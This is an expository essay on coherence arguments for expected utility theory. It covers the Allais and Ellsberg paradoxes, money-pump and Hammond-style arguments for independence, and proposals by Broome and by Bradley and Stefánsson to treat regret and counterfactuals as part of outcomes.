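# Regret, History-Dependent Preferences and Coherence Arguments for Expected Utility

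## Expected utility and the choices that break it

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure of the outcome. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the largest sum. Several well-known arguments for the theory are coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent who chooses differently will sometimes do worse by its own standards.

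Whether a choice violates expected utility theory can depend on what counts as an outcome. Suppose a woman turns down a sure million dollars for a gamble that has a 99% chance of paying at least as much, and she wins nothing. She and her neighbour, who was never offered a million, both have $0, but she might prefer to be in her neighbour's position because she has to live with having refused the money. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) makes the same point with a choice between an exciting but insecure job and a duller but safe one. Someone who takes the exciting job and loses it may find unemployment worse for knowing that they could have taken the safe one. Some very common choices conflict with expected utility theory if $0 after a refused million is the same outcome as plain $0. Treating the two as different outcomes may make those choices consistent with the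 theory, but it also makes it harder to say which choices the theory rules out.

### Prospects, outcomes and axioms

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book defending the theory, Gustafsson (2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. So if the woman cares about the refusal, her $0 is a different outcome from her neighbour's. But many textbook examples describe outcomes only by sums of money, which causes most of the problems.

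A prospect, or lottery, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. According to expected utility theory there is a function u, giving each outcome o a utility, such that the agent finds prospect X at least as good as prospect Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o)

where p_X(o) is the probability of o in X and the sums run over all outcomes.

Why should anyone's preferences have that form? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, gave an answer in 1947 by deriving the formula from a few conditions on preferences. Other theorists reworked the list over the following years. In the usual notation, X ≿ Y means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y, X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X, and pX + (1−p)Z is a mixture: a prospect that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The axioms are then:

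- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both. The agent can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. Nothing is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Independence: for any Z, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≿ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≿ pY + (1−p)Z. Mixing both prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

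An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some function u makes the formula true, and u is then unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. An observer can describe any such agent as maximising expected utility, whether or not the agent calculates it.

Most of what follows depends on independence, which itself relies on an assumption that usually goes unstated. In the notation, a two-stage lottery, whose prizes are themselves lottery tickets, is the same prospect as a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, a historical study of the most famous counterexample, calls this the principle of compound lotteries. He points out that a choice that violates expected utility could logically violate this principle and not independence. Most theorists have blamed independence, partly because that makes it easier to build rival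 theories.

The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases where the probabilities are not given. In his version, an option assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and the agent's preferences determine both probabilities and utilities. The counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle. Savage (2012) introduced it in *The sure-thing principle*, first published in 1954, with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy without waiting. Formally, if two options give the same result in some states, replacing that shared result with any other shared result should not change the preference between the options.

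Independence and the sure-thing principle are distinct conditions, but they look alike and philosophers often treat them as one. Bradley and Stefánsson, for example, call both "separability". Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, stress that independence requires more than the sure-thing principle, so rescuing the sure-thing principle would not by itself rescue independence.

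The best-known informal defence of either condition comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. If a coin lands heads, whatever tails would have brought never happens, so it should not "contaminate" a preference between the things heads might bring. Regret is a case of such contamination, because a person who feels it judges what heads brings partly by what tails would have brought.

### The Allais choices

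In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate expected utility theory. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs. The version below uses round dollar sums and a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| 1B | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| 2A | $1M | $1M | $0 |
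| 2B | $0 | $5M | $0 |

The first choice is between 1A and 1B, the second between 2A and 2B. A common pattern is to take the sure million in the first and the long shot at five million in the second. No utility function over money fits both preferences:

1A ≻ 1B requires u($1M) > 0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5M) + 0.89u($1M), so 0.11u($1M) > 0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5M).

2B ≻ 2A requires 0.90u($0) + 0.10u($5M) > 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0), so 0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5M) > 0.11u($1M).

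The second line ends with the reverse of the first. This contradiction arises whatever the three utilities are, so it remains even if the fifth million matters less than the first.

The table shows why the pattern conflicts with the sure-thing principle. In each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same under both options. Without that column, 1A is identical to 2A and 1B to 2B, so the principle requires the same preference in both choices. The independence axiom leads to the same conclusion using probabilities. Let L be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5M and a 1/11 chance of nothing. In each choice, option A gives an 11% chance of $1M, option B gives an 11% chance of L, and the other 89% is common to both. Someone who prefers $1M to L should therefore take 1A and 2A, and someone who prefers L should take 1B and 2B.

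In a conversation on the fringes of a conference in Paris in May 1952, Allais put one or more such problems to Savage, whose answers violated his own theory. Savage later laid the prizes out by ticket, much as above, decided that his second preference had been a mistake, and reversed it. But his argument depends on the layout he chose, and the probabilities alone do not settle which tickets carry which prizes. Mongin credits the economist Ole Hagen with finding this gap first. If 2B's $5M is moved from tickets 2–11 to tickets 91–100, its probabilities stay the same, but covering the shared columns no longer makes the two choices identical. Savage's original preferences would then not violate the sure-thing principle, though they would still violate independence.

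### The Ellsberg urn

Allais's counterexample concerned utilities, but another concerns probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, imagined an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A player draws one ball, and four bets are on offer.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
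| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would sooner bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they pick the bet whose odds they know: one in three for red, two in three for black or yellow. Anyone who wants the $100 and maximises expected utility takes the likelier bet, so the preferences require:

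Red ≻ Black: P(red) > P(black).

Black or yellow ≻ Red or yellow: P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red).

The yellow column should make no difference here, since it pays the same under both options in each choice. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that such choices do not reflect any probabilities, even rough ones, but he found the behaviour deliberate and orderly. Decision theorists now use his word "ambiguity" for uncertainty in which the agent does not know the probabilities.

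### What Allais was arguing

Allais meant his choices to challenge expected utility theory as a norm for rational people. Textbooks usually present them as an experimental finding that people do not maximise expected utility, but Mongin shows that this was not Allais's reading and dates it to the late 1970s. At the Paris conference, hardly anyone defended the theory as a description of behaviour. Samuelson, who opposed Allais, called it "rather insignificant" for explaining what real people do and said that he would defend it only as a norm. Allais was delighted and told the meeting that the one question was whether a rational man ought to follow the theory. He wrote his examples down that summer, after his more abstract arguments had persuaded nobody.

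Allais argued, roughly, that rationality in the abstract requires an agent to order prospects, to use objective probabilities where they exist, and never to prefer a prospect that gives a worse chance of reaching each level of gain. These requirements are too weak to yield expected utility. He held that one can also look at how people whom everyone regards as rational choose, and he thought that some very prudent ones choose 1A and 2B.

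He gave two reasons why they might. One is that people value certainty. Option 1A guarantees a fortune, and a cautious person may reasonably decline to risk it, even for a good chance of a larger one. In the second choice, both options will probably pay nothing, so the same person has no guarantee to protect and can choose by the size of the prize.

Allais's other, more abstract reason is that the chances in a prospect complement one another, so they cannot be valued separately and added up. Eleven chances of a million may differ in value depending on whether the remaining 89 also bring a million or bring nothing. Independence rules this out. An example from the same conference suggests that the complementarity argument also applies more widely. Georges Morlat, an economic engineer, asked his audience to compare a 1% risk of the guillotine with a 2% risk, where the riskier option also brought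 an even chance of a million francs in place of two thousand. He then raised the risks to 49% and 50%. He reported that many sensible people refuse the extra percentage point of risk in the first case and accept it in the second. None of his options is certain to turn out well, so the pull of certainty cannot be the whole explanation.

Allais doesn't mention regret in either of his reasons, though it is closely related to both. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, someone who turns down a sure prize and wins nothing has a great deal to regret, whereas someone who wins nothing in the second choice can reflect that the safer option would very likely have paid nothing either.

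Mongin judges that the two reasons make the choices intelligible but not obligatory. Giving extra weight to certainty is a taste, much like wanting a second million less than the first, and a consistency requirement neither requires nor rules out tastes. This is enough to rebut Samuelson's claim that the axioms follow from the very idea of rationality, but it doesn't show that people who obey the axioms are irrational, which Allais was also tempted to argue.

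### Money pumps and coherence arguments

Defenders of expected utility need more than the axioms' own appeal to show that violating them is irrational. They usually try to show the harm that a violation does. Gustafsson retells an example from 1955 in which a new professor is considering three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, since each step up in rank means only slightly less pay. But the pay gap between full and assistant is large enough to outweigh prestige, so the professor also prefers assistant to full, which makes the preferences cyclic.

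The professor starts with the full professorship. For $20 the dean swaps it for the assistant contract, for another $20 swaps that for the associate contract, and for a third $20 hands back the full professorship. The professor now holds the original contract, is $60 poorer, and has the same reason to trade as before. This is a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. The payment can be anything the agent would rather not lose.

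The argument works only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to a better-informed trader is no sign of irrationality. Theorists draw the situation as a decision tree, with squares where the agent chooses, circles where chance decides, and branches for what can happen next. The tree shows that the simple pump fails against anyone who looks ahead. In a version where only the last swap costs money, the professor reasons backwards from the end and sees that accepting the associate contract will lead to buying back the full professorship at a loss. The second offer is therefore a choice between keeping the assistant contract and getting the full professorship minus a fee. The professor prefers the assistant contract, stops there, and pays nothing. This reasoning is called backward induction, and Gustafsson has to design more elaborate pumps to exploit agents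 who use it.

A money-pump argument is one kind of coherence argument. The general claim is that an agent who cannot be described as maximising expected utility will, in some situation, choose a plan that is worse by its own standards. The situation need never arise, because its mere possibility is supposed to reveal a fault in the preferences themselves. Whether a plan is worse by the agent's own standards depends, however, on which outcomes count as the same. The professor has lost $60 for nothing only if a full professorship regained after three swaps is the same outcome as one never given up. That hardly seems worth disputing for employment contracts, but in the case of the woman with $0, the dispute is about whether her history makes the outcome different.

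Philosophers and economists have responded to the Allais choices in several ways. Some hold that people who make these choices can be exploited, as the professor can, by a money pump that involves chance, and should change their preferences. Others keep both the choices and the theory by counting regret as part of the outcome. Ticket 1 then pays "$0 with regret" under 1B and plain $0 under 2B, so the choices no longer contradict the theory. The decision analyst Howard Raiffa objected to this as early as 1968, in a line that Baccelli and Mongin quote: "no longer is zero the same as zero". Regret theory leaves the outcomes unchanged and replaces expected utility with a formula in which the value of a result depends on what the rejected option would have paid.

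The remaining answer concerns branches of the tree that can no longer be reached. If the lottery operator announces that the winning ticket is between 1 and 11 and lets the player choose again, the player now chooses between a sure million and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million, whichever of Allais's two choices they started with. A player who takes the million in one case and the gamble in the other is responding to what tickets 12–100 would have paid, although none of them can now win. Samuelson's remark about the coin implies that this is a mistake. Allais replied in 1952 that judging a prospect only after part of the uncertainty has been resolved ignores how its chances combine. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina used a similar idea to build a full defence of such players.

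## The case that such choices can be exploited

Savage first chose as Allais expected and then changed his mind. The case against Allais's choices often begins with Savage's reasoning, which Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) go through step by step in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Savage said his first answers had seemed natural. Between 1A and 1B, a larger fortune did not seem worth even a small risk of ending up with nothing. Between 2A and 2B, the chances of winning were almost equal, so he chose the bigger prize.

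Then he laid the prizes out by ticket and set aside tickets 12–100, where his choice made no difference. Both choices then depended on whether he would give up a sure fortune for a ten-in-eleven chance of one five times as large. He found that he would not, which agreed with his choice of 1A but also favoured 2A, so he switched from 2B to 2A. He admitted that he still felt drawn to his original answers.

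Savage used a story about a car radio, quoted in Hammond's (2022) *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, to explain how a preference can be a mistake even if it is only a matter of taste. In the story, a customer has picked out a car priced at $2,134.56. Adding a radio would raise the bill to $2,228.41, which seems a small increase on so large a sum, so he is inclined to add one. Then he asks himself whether he would pay $93.85 for a radio if the car were already his, and sees that he would not. Similarly, one extra chance in a hundred looks trifling when the alternative is a prize five times as large, but it looks different to someone who considers only tickets 1–11.

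Dietrich and colleagues think that this is genuine reasoning. Savage started from his preferences rather than from the belief that rationality requires him to obey the sure-thing principle. He considered what he preferred on the assumption that tickets 1–11 contained the winner, added that he was indifferent if they did not, and arrived at a new preference. Dietrich and colleagues deny, however, that this reasoning entitles economists to correct other people. An observer who sees that someone's choices conflict cannot tell from that alone which choice is the mistake. And Allais would not have accepted Savage's step of setting aside tickets 12–100, since those tickets are most of what makes 1A safe.

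Samuelson's remark about the coin supports that step. Goods that a person uses together can affect each other's value, as a left shoe is worth little without the right one. But a person can't receive both the heads prize and the tails prize, because the coin lands only one way up. By this reasoning, Allais was wrong to say that the chances in a prospect complement one another, since tickets 1–11 and tickets 12–100 never pay out together. The argument is less convincing against regret, because someone whose coin has landed heads can still feel bad about what tails would have paid.

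### Paying to flip a switch

Neither Savage nor Samuelson showed that Allais's choices harm anyone. A simple attempt to show this uses smaller prizes. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $24,000 to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but also prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. These preferences violate independence, because each option in the second pair is a 34% chance of getting the option with the same prize in the first pair.

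At noon, someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the agent gets nothing. Otherwise, at 12:05, a switch determines the prize: setting A pays $24,000, and setting B gives a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The switch starts at A. Before noon, A gives a 34% chance of $24,000 and B a 33% chance of $27,000. The agent prefers B, so it pays a cent to move the switch. If the die then shows 34 or less, A gives a sure $24,000, which the agent prefers to B, so it pays another cent to move the switch back and has spent two cents to return to the original setting.

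This scheme fails against an agent that knows both offers are coming. The agent can predict that it will move the switch back after noon if the game continues, so it cannot get the 33% chance of $27,000 by paying the first cent. It therefore leaves the switch at A and pays nothing.

But foresight can also cost the agent money. Suppose the switch starts at B, and the agent can move it to A for free after noon. Before noon the agent wants the switch to stay at B, but it knows that it will move the switch to A if the die comes up low. If someone offers before noon to lock the switch at B for a cent, the agent accepts, because otherwise it will in effect have the 34% chance of $24,000, which it likes less. Yet it could have kept B for free by declining the offer and leaving the switch alone. Gustafsson calls this design the Independence Money Pump.

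### A pump for Allais's own choices

Fixing the switch does not exploit everyone who makes Allais's original choices. The design relies on what the agent would choose after the die has come up low. With Allais's prizes, that choice is between a sure million and L, the gamble with a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. Someone can prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A without having a settled preference between the sure million and L. Gustafsson therefore built another pump, the Constant-Outcomes Money Pump, which uses only the two preferences Allais described. It adapts an argument that Raiffa published in 1968. The agent in Raiffa's cases did not end up with its original gamble minus a payment, and neither did the agent in Gustafsson's earlier attempt, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*.

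The agent starts with a gamble that depends on a fair coin and on the lottery with 100 tickets. If the coin lands heads, the agent holds 2A. If it lands tails, the agent holds 1B. Each is the option it likes less in its pair. The agent knows in advance that it will receive these offers:

- At the start, it can pay $100 to keep this gamble and hear no more offers.
- If it refuses and the coin lands heads, it can swap 2A for 2B at a cost of $200.
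- If it refuses and the coin lands tails, it can swap 1B for 1A at a cost of $200.

The lottery operator draws the ticket last. The fees only need to be small enough that the agent still prefers 2B minus $200 to 2A, and 1A minus $200 to 1B.

An agent that uses backward induction begins with the later offers. After heads, it would pay $200 to swap 2A for 2B, and after tails, it would pay $200 to swap 1B for 1A. So if it refuses to pay $100 at the start, it will end up with 2B or 1A, depending on the coin, and be $200 poorer, rather than keep the original gamble.

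| Coin and ticket | Chance | Refuse every offer | Pay $100 at the start | Refuse at the start, swap later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, 1 | 0.5% | $1M | $1M − $100 | −$200 |
| Heads, 2–11 | 5% | $1M | $1M − $100 | $5M − $200 |
| Heads, 12–100 | 44.5% | $0 | −$100 | −$200 |
| Tails, 1 | 0.5% | $0 | −$100 | $1M − $200 |
| Tails, 2–11 | 5% | $5M | $5M − $100 | $1M − $200 |
| Tails, 12–100 | 44.5% | $1M | $1M − $100 | $1M − $200 |

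Before fees, all three plans give a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing. The later swaps only change which combinations of coin and ticket win which prize. The agent is therefore comparing the same chances at a cost of $100 or $200, and it pays the $100.

The agent could have had those chances for free. In every row of the table, paying at the start leaves it $100 worse off than refusing every offer. No attitude to risk can justify paying, because the agent ends up with the same prize and less money however the coin and the lottery turn out.

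Gustafsson uses the same design against people who make Ellsberg's choices. The agent starts with a bet on "red or yellow" if a coin lands heads and a bet on black if it lands tails. It can pay a dollar at once to keep these bets, or wait for the toss and then have the option of paying two dollars to swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", or black for red. It would make either swap, because each replaces unknown odds with known ones. Before the toss, however, the original gamble already has a 50% chance of winning whatever the mixture of balls, because each colour wins on exactly one side of the coin. The same is true of the gamble with both swaps. Waiting would therefore lose the agent two dollars without improving its chances, so this agent too pays a dollar at the start for bets it could have kept for free.

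### What the pump assumes

Gustafsson's argument rests on several premises, and critics of it mostly dispute the first two below.

- Decision-tree separability: a choice should depend only on what can still be reached. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent should ignore the fact that tails would have brought 1B.
- Fixed preferences: the agent does not revise its preferences during the series of offers.
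- Backward induction: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account.
- A margin of preference: if the agent prefers one prospect to another, it would still prefer it after some small charge.
- Dominance: if two gambles offer the same prizes with the same chances, except that one charges a higher fee throughout, the agent prefers the cheaper one.
- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
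- No luck in being rational: if a set of preferences forces an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, the preferences are irrational even if that situation never arises.
- Possibility: the series of offers could really occur, with the outcomes as described.

Separability, fixed preferences, backward induction, the margin and dominance together imply that a person with Allais's preferences would pay, provided the situation is possible. The claim that the person is irrational also depends on the premises about exploitation and luck. No proof can settle whether a rational agent must accept any of these premises.

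Some of these assumptions are hard to reject. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends Allais's choices, accepts a dominance principle stronger than the one Gustafsson uses. Backward induction is often controversial because it can require an agent to trust its future judgement even after it has made a mistake. It doesn't require that here, because it recommends paying at once, after which there are no more choices. The agent needs to trust itself only at points it can reach without having made a mistake.

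It is less clear what the payment proves. If an agent knows it will swap later, paying $100 now to save $200 seems sensible. Gustafsson agrees, but blames the preferences that make this the agent's best option. Nothing outside the agent stops it from refusing every offer.

The philosopher Brian Hedden compares such an agent to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He argues that since nobody concludes that the players are irrational, we shouldn't conclude it about one person at different times. Gustafsson replies that the players want different things, whereas the agent in the money pump has the same preferences throughout and should be able to coordinate with itself. This reply depends on the premise that the agent's preferences stay fixed. Gustafsson defends that premise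 by saying that if the agent has to change its preferences to avoid paying, something was wrong with the original ones.

But an agent can treat the offers differently without changing its mind. It may always have preferred 2B to 2A when those were its only options, and always have preferred to keep 2A when a coin toss could have brought 1B instead. These preferences are history-dependent, and separability excludes them by treating the choice after heads as an ordinary choice between 2A and 2B. So the pump exploits an agent whose preferences fit separability and otherwise follow Allais's pattern, but it does not show that an agent must have such preferences. Defenders of resolute choice object at the same point, saying that the agent can keep to a plan of refusing every offer.

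There is also disagreement about when to judge the agent's success. Refusing every offer best serves its preferences at the start, but swapping best serves its preferences after the coin lands. Gustafsson discusses the objection that an agent need only do well by one of these standards, so a conflict between them is no evidence of irrationality. He thinks a rational agent should meet both, and notes that they never conflict for someone who maximises expected utility. That makes expected utility attractive to anyone who already accepts both standards. But someone who thinks each choice should simply serve the preferences one has at the time can say that the agent in the pump made no mistake, even though it ended up with less money.

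By itself, the pump supports only a weaker principle than the independence axiom. It counts against reversing a preference when an outcome shared by both options is replaced with another, as Allais's and Ellsberg's choosers do. Gustafsson needs additional premises to establish the version of independence used to derive expected utility. These include completeness and transitivity, for which he gives separate money-pump arguments. He offers only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity, in which the exploiter must accept a very small risk of giving something up.

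### Hammond's argument from consequences

In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond derived independence without any exploiter or fees. He placed two main demands on how an agent should behave in every decision tree of a very broad class. First, it should behave in the remaining part of a tree exactly as it would if that part were the whole tree. Second, what it ends up choosing should depend only on the consequences it can bring about and their probabilities, not on the shape of the tree. He called the second demand consequentialism, though it is not the moral theory of that name.

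Allais's lottery shows how independence follows. In one tree, chance moves first. The agent has an 89% chance of receiving a fixed prize Z and an 11% chance of getting to choose between a sure million and L. In another tree, the agent chooses first, between an 11% chance of a million and an 11% chance of L, each combined with an 89% chance of Z.

Suppose the agent would take the million over L if that were the whole problem. Then it must also take the million when it reaches that choice in the chance-first tree, whatever Z is. The choice-first tree offers the same two prospects, so there too the agent must pick the one that gives the million instead of L. That prospect is 1A if Z is a million and 2A if Z is nothing. By the same reasoning, an agent that would take L must choose 1B and 2B. Nobody can satisfy Hammond's demands and choose 1A and 2B unless they are indifferent between the million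 and L, in which case they must also be indifferent in both of Allais's choices.

This argument depends on the two trees having the same consequences, which they do if a consequence is just a sum of money. But suppose the agent chooses L in the chance-first tree, with Z equal to nothing, and wins nothing. It has turned down a sure million, whereas an agent that chooses 2B at the outset and wins nothing has not. If that difference belongs in the description of the consequences, the two trees lead to different prospects, and consequentialism does not require the same choice in both.

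Hammond has since restated the theory in terms of regret. In the 2022 paper, a rational agent avoids "predictably regrettable consequences", which come from mistakes that it could have recognised beforehand. His example is overpaying for the car radio. Losing a gamble that was worth taking does not count, because it is bad luck. Hammond also does not mean the feeling of regret that Graham Loomes, Robert Sugden and other economists have studied. He treats that feeling as part of the consequence, so it can affect how good the consequence is, as money or health can.

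He then proves that an agent's preferences allow it to avoid predictably regrettable consequences in every finite tree if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict version of the sure-thing principle. These conditions do not quite guarantee that the agent maximises expected utility. For example, an agent that always minimises the chance of its worst outcome, and considers the chance of its best outcome only to break ties, meets all of Hammond's conditions, yet no single utility function can represent its preferences. Ruling out such agents requires a continuity condition, and the full theory of subjective probabilities and utilities requires some further assumptions.

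Hammond's theorem excludes closed branches by definition. He defines the agent's behaviour at each point as a response to the part of the tree still ahead, so two situations with the same future call for the same behaviour whatever came before. He recognises that people often plan one thing and do another, but regards this as irrelevant because an agent can revise its plan at each point and only its actual choices have consequences. Someone who thinks that an earlier plan or a lost opportunity should still count will reject this definition, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it.

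*Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* also argues that principles like Hammond's exclude fairness, guilt, disappointment and regret from deliberation, and are therefore unacceptable as requirements. Hammond's 2022 treatment of felt regret answers part of this objection, because an agent may give regret any weight if regret is among the consequences. But if losing after refusing a sure million is a different consequence from simply losing, a person can choose 1A and 2B without violating independence, and Hammond's theorem gives them no reason to change either choice.

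## The view that regret is part of the outcome

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a rule for deciding when two results are different outcomes. As Bradley and Stefánsson explain it, the description of an outcome should include any property that makes it rational to value the outcome differently. Getting nothing is worse for someone who regrets having turned down a fortune, so "$0 having refused a sure million" and "$0" are different outcomes. People who make Allais's choices for this reason break no axiom, and Savage did not need to change his mind.

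Broome was not trying to weaken expected utility theory, and he agreed with Samuelson that something that never happens can hardly affect the value of something that does. But regret does happen, so if a woman gambles, loses and regrets it, a full description of the outcome would include her regret.

### What happens to the axioms

Let $0* stand for "$0 having refused a sure million". The four options are then:

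| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| 1B | $0* | $5M | $1M |
| 2A | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| 2B | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, use a table like this to examine the argument. If we cover tickets 12–100, 1A is still identical to 2A, but 1B now differs from 2B on ticket 1. The sure-thing principle therefore doesn't require the same preference in both choices.

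Independence stops applying for the same reason. In the original version, options 1B and 2B each contained an 11% chance of the same gamble L. Now 1B contains an 11% chance of a different gamble, L*, whose losing ticket pays $0*. The two preferences require:

1A ≻ 1B: u($1M) > (10/11)u($5M) + (1/11)u($0*).

2B ≻ 2A: (10/11)u($5M) + (1/11)u($0) > u($1M).

These two conditions are compatible if $0* is bad enough. Suppose u($0) is 0, u($1M) is 10 and u($5M) is 12. The second line holds because 120/11 is about 10.9, which is greater than u($1M), and the first holds whenever u($0*) is below −10. An agent with these utilities maximises expected utility by choosing 1A and 2B.

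Mongin and Baccelli reject this defence of the theory, partly because they think it succeeds only in a logically trivial sense. They also doubt its psychology. If two people reach the final stage of a two-stage lottery, one through 1B and the other through 2B, each has a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. If both lose, Mongin and Baccelli see no reason why one should feel worse than the other, because how they got there should no longer matter.

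A regretful person could answer that only the person who chose 1B turned down a guarantee. But on ticket 1, the person who chose 2B also missed the million that 2A would have paid. So the redescription works only if the regret comes from refusing the guarantee. If people instead compare what they got with what the other option would have paid on the same ticket, they have equal reason for regret under 1B and 2B.

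Broome himself noted a further difficulty. Savage's theory allows any outcome to be paired with any state, so the agent must have preferences even about an option that pays $0* on every ticket. Broome calls this requirement the rectangular field assumption. It is hard to say what such an option would be if there was no sure million to refuse. The assumption is one reason Bradley and Stefánsson used a different theory.

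### The kidney lottery

What might have been can matter even when nobody feels regret. Bradley and Stefánsson take their second case from the economist Peter Diamond. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal need for it and equal rights to it. Many people would rather toss a fair coin than simply give the kidney to either patient.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
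| Give it to Ann | Ann | Ann |
| Give it to Bob | Bob | Bob |
| Toss for it | Bob | Ann |

If the only outcomes are "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney", the toss is worth ½u(Ann) + ½u(Bob). An average of two numbers can't be greater than both, so no utility function ranks the toss above both other policies.

The preference also conflicts with the sure-thing principle. Ann gets the kidney on tails whether we toss the coin or simply give the kidney to her. Changing that shared result from Ann to Bob turns the toss into "give it to Bob", and turns "give it to Ann" into a toss with the sides reversed. Under the principle, someone who prefers the original toss to giving Ann the kidney must also prefer giving it to Bob over the reversed toss, even though the reversed toss is just as fair as the original.

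Broome's rule would deal with this by adding fairness to the outcome, as it added regret in Allais's case. Bradley and Stefánsson think such a label leaves too much unexplained. On their account, the toss makes "Bob gets the kidney" fair because Ann would have got it if the coin had landed the other way. Allais's case has the same structure, because getting nothing is worse when another choice would have guaranteed a prize. Both preferences depend on counterfactuals, which are facts about what would have happened if something had been different.

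### Separability and ethical actualism

Bradley and Stefánsson find two principles in Samuelson's remark about the coin, which seems to support only one. The first, separability, is that the value of what would happen on heads does not depend on what would happen on tails. The second, ethical actualism, is that only what actually happens matters. Many theorists have assumed that actualism implies separability.

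Neither implies the other. Suppose the coin has landed heads, and someone still thinks it better if Bob would have got the kidney on tails. That person rejects ethical actualism. But if they would think this no matter who got the kidney on heads, they still value the outcomes of heads and tails separately.

In the opposite case, a prize is in one of two boxes. A woman who cares only about what she actually wins is about to open the left box when she learns that the right one would have given her the prize. This is bad news for her because it means the left box is empty. She accepts ethical actualism, but she can't value what one box would give her independently of what the other would, since she can infer one from the other.

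### Adding counterfactuals to Jeffrey's theory

Bradley and Stefánsson build on a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which an agent has preferences between propositions. Acts are propositions that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition A is

Des(A) = Σ Des(w) · P(w | A)

where each w is a possible world, meaning a complete way things might be, and P(w | A) is its probability given that A is true. Jeffrey's theory does not require separability. On its own, though, it does no better with the kidney, because the desirability of the toss is still an average of the desirabilities of "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it".

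The extended theory adds a way to express what would have happened. In this theory, a basic possibility is a list that begins with the actual world. Each further entry is the world that would have been actual on some supposition, such as that the coin landed tails. The agent assigns probabilities and desirabilities to whole lists. If the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, this can then be more desirable when Ann would have got it on tails than when Bob would have got it on tails too.

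Suppose a list has desirability 10 if the other patient would have won had the coin landed the other way, and 8 if the same patient wins either way. The toss is then worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 10 = 10, and giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 8. Similarly, Allais's preference requires only that winning nothing after taking the risky option be less desirable when the other option would have guaranteed a prize than when it would not.

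These preferences satisfy the axioms of Jeffrey's theory. The main axiom, averaging, requires that if two propositions can't both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true ranks no higher than the better and no lower than the worse. Averaging places no limit on how much a counterfactual may matter.

Bradley and Stefánsson see an advantage in handling both Allais's and Diamond's cases with the same device. They contrast it with Buchak's theory, which accommodates Allais's choices by giving extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. Her theory doesn't accommodate Diamond's choices, because in it a lottery is never worth more than its best prize.

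They deny that such an agent maximises expected utility because they count a desirability function as an expected utility only if the value of an act is the sum of the desirabilities of its results in the possible states, each weighted by the state's probability. They prove that any function of this kind must satisfy separability and a strong form of ethical actualism. Diamond's and Allais's preferences violate actualism, so agents who hold them maximise desirability without maximising expected utility.

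The proof also implies that an expected-utility maximiser in this sense must treat what actually happens as probabilistically independent of what would have happened otherwise. In the two-box example, someone who opens one box and finds it empty should conclude that the other would have held the prize, but this good inference violates the condition. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality can't require expected utility maximisation.

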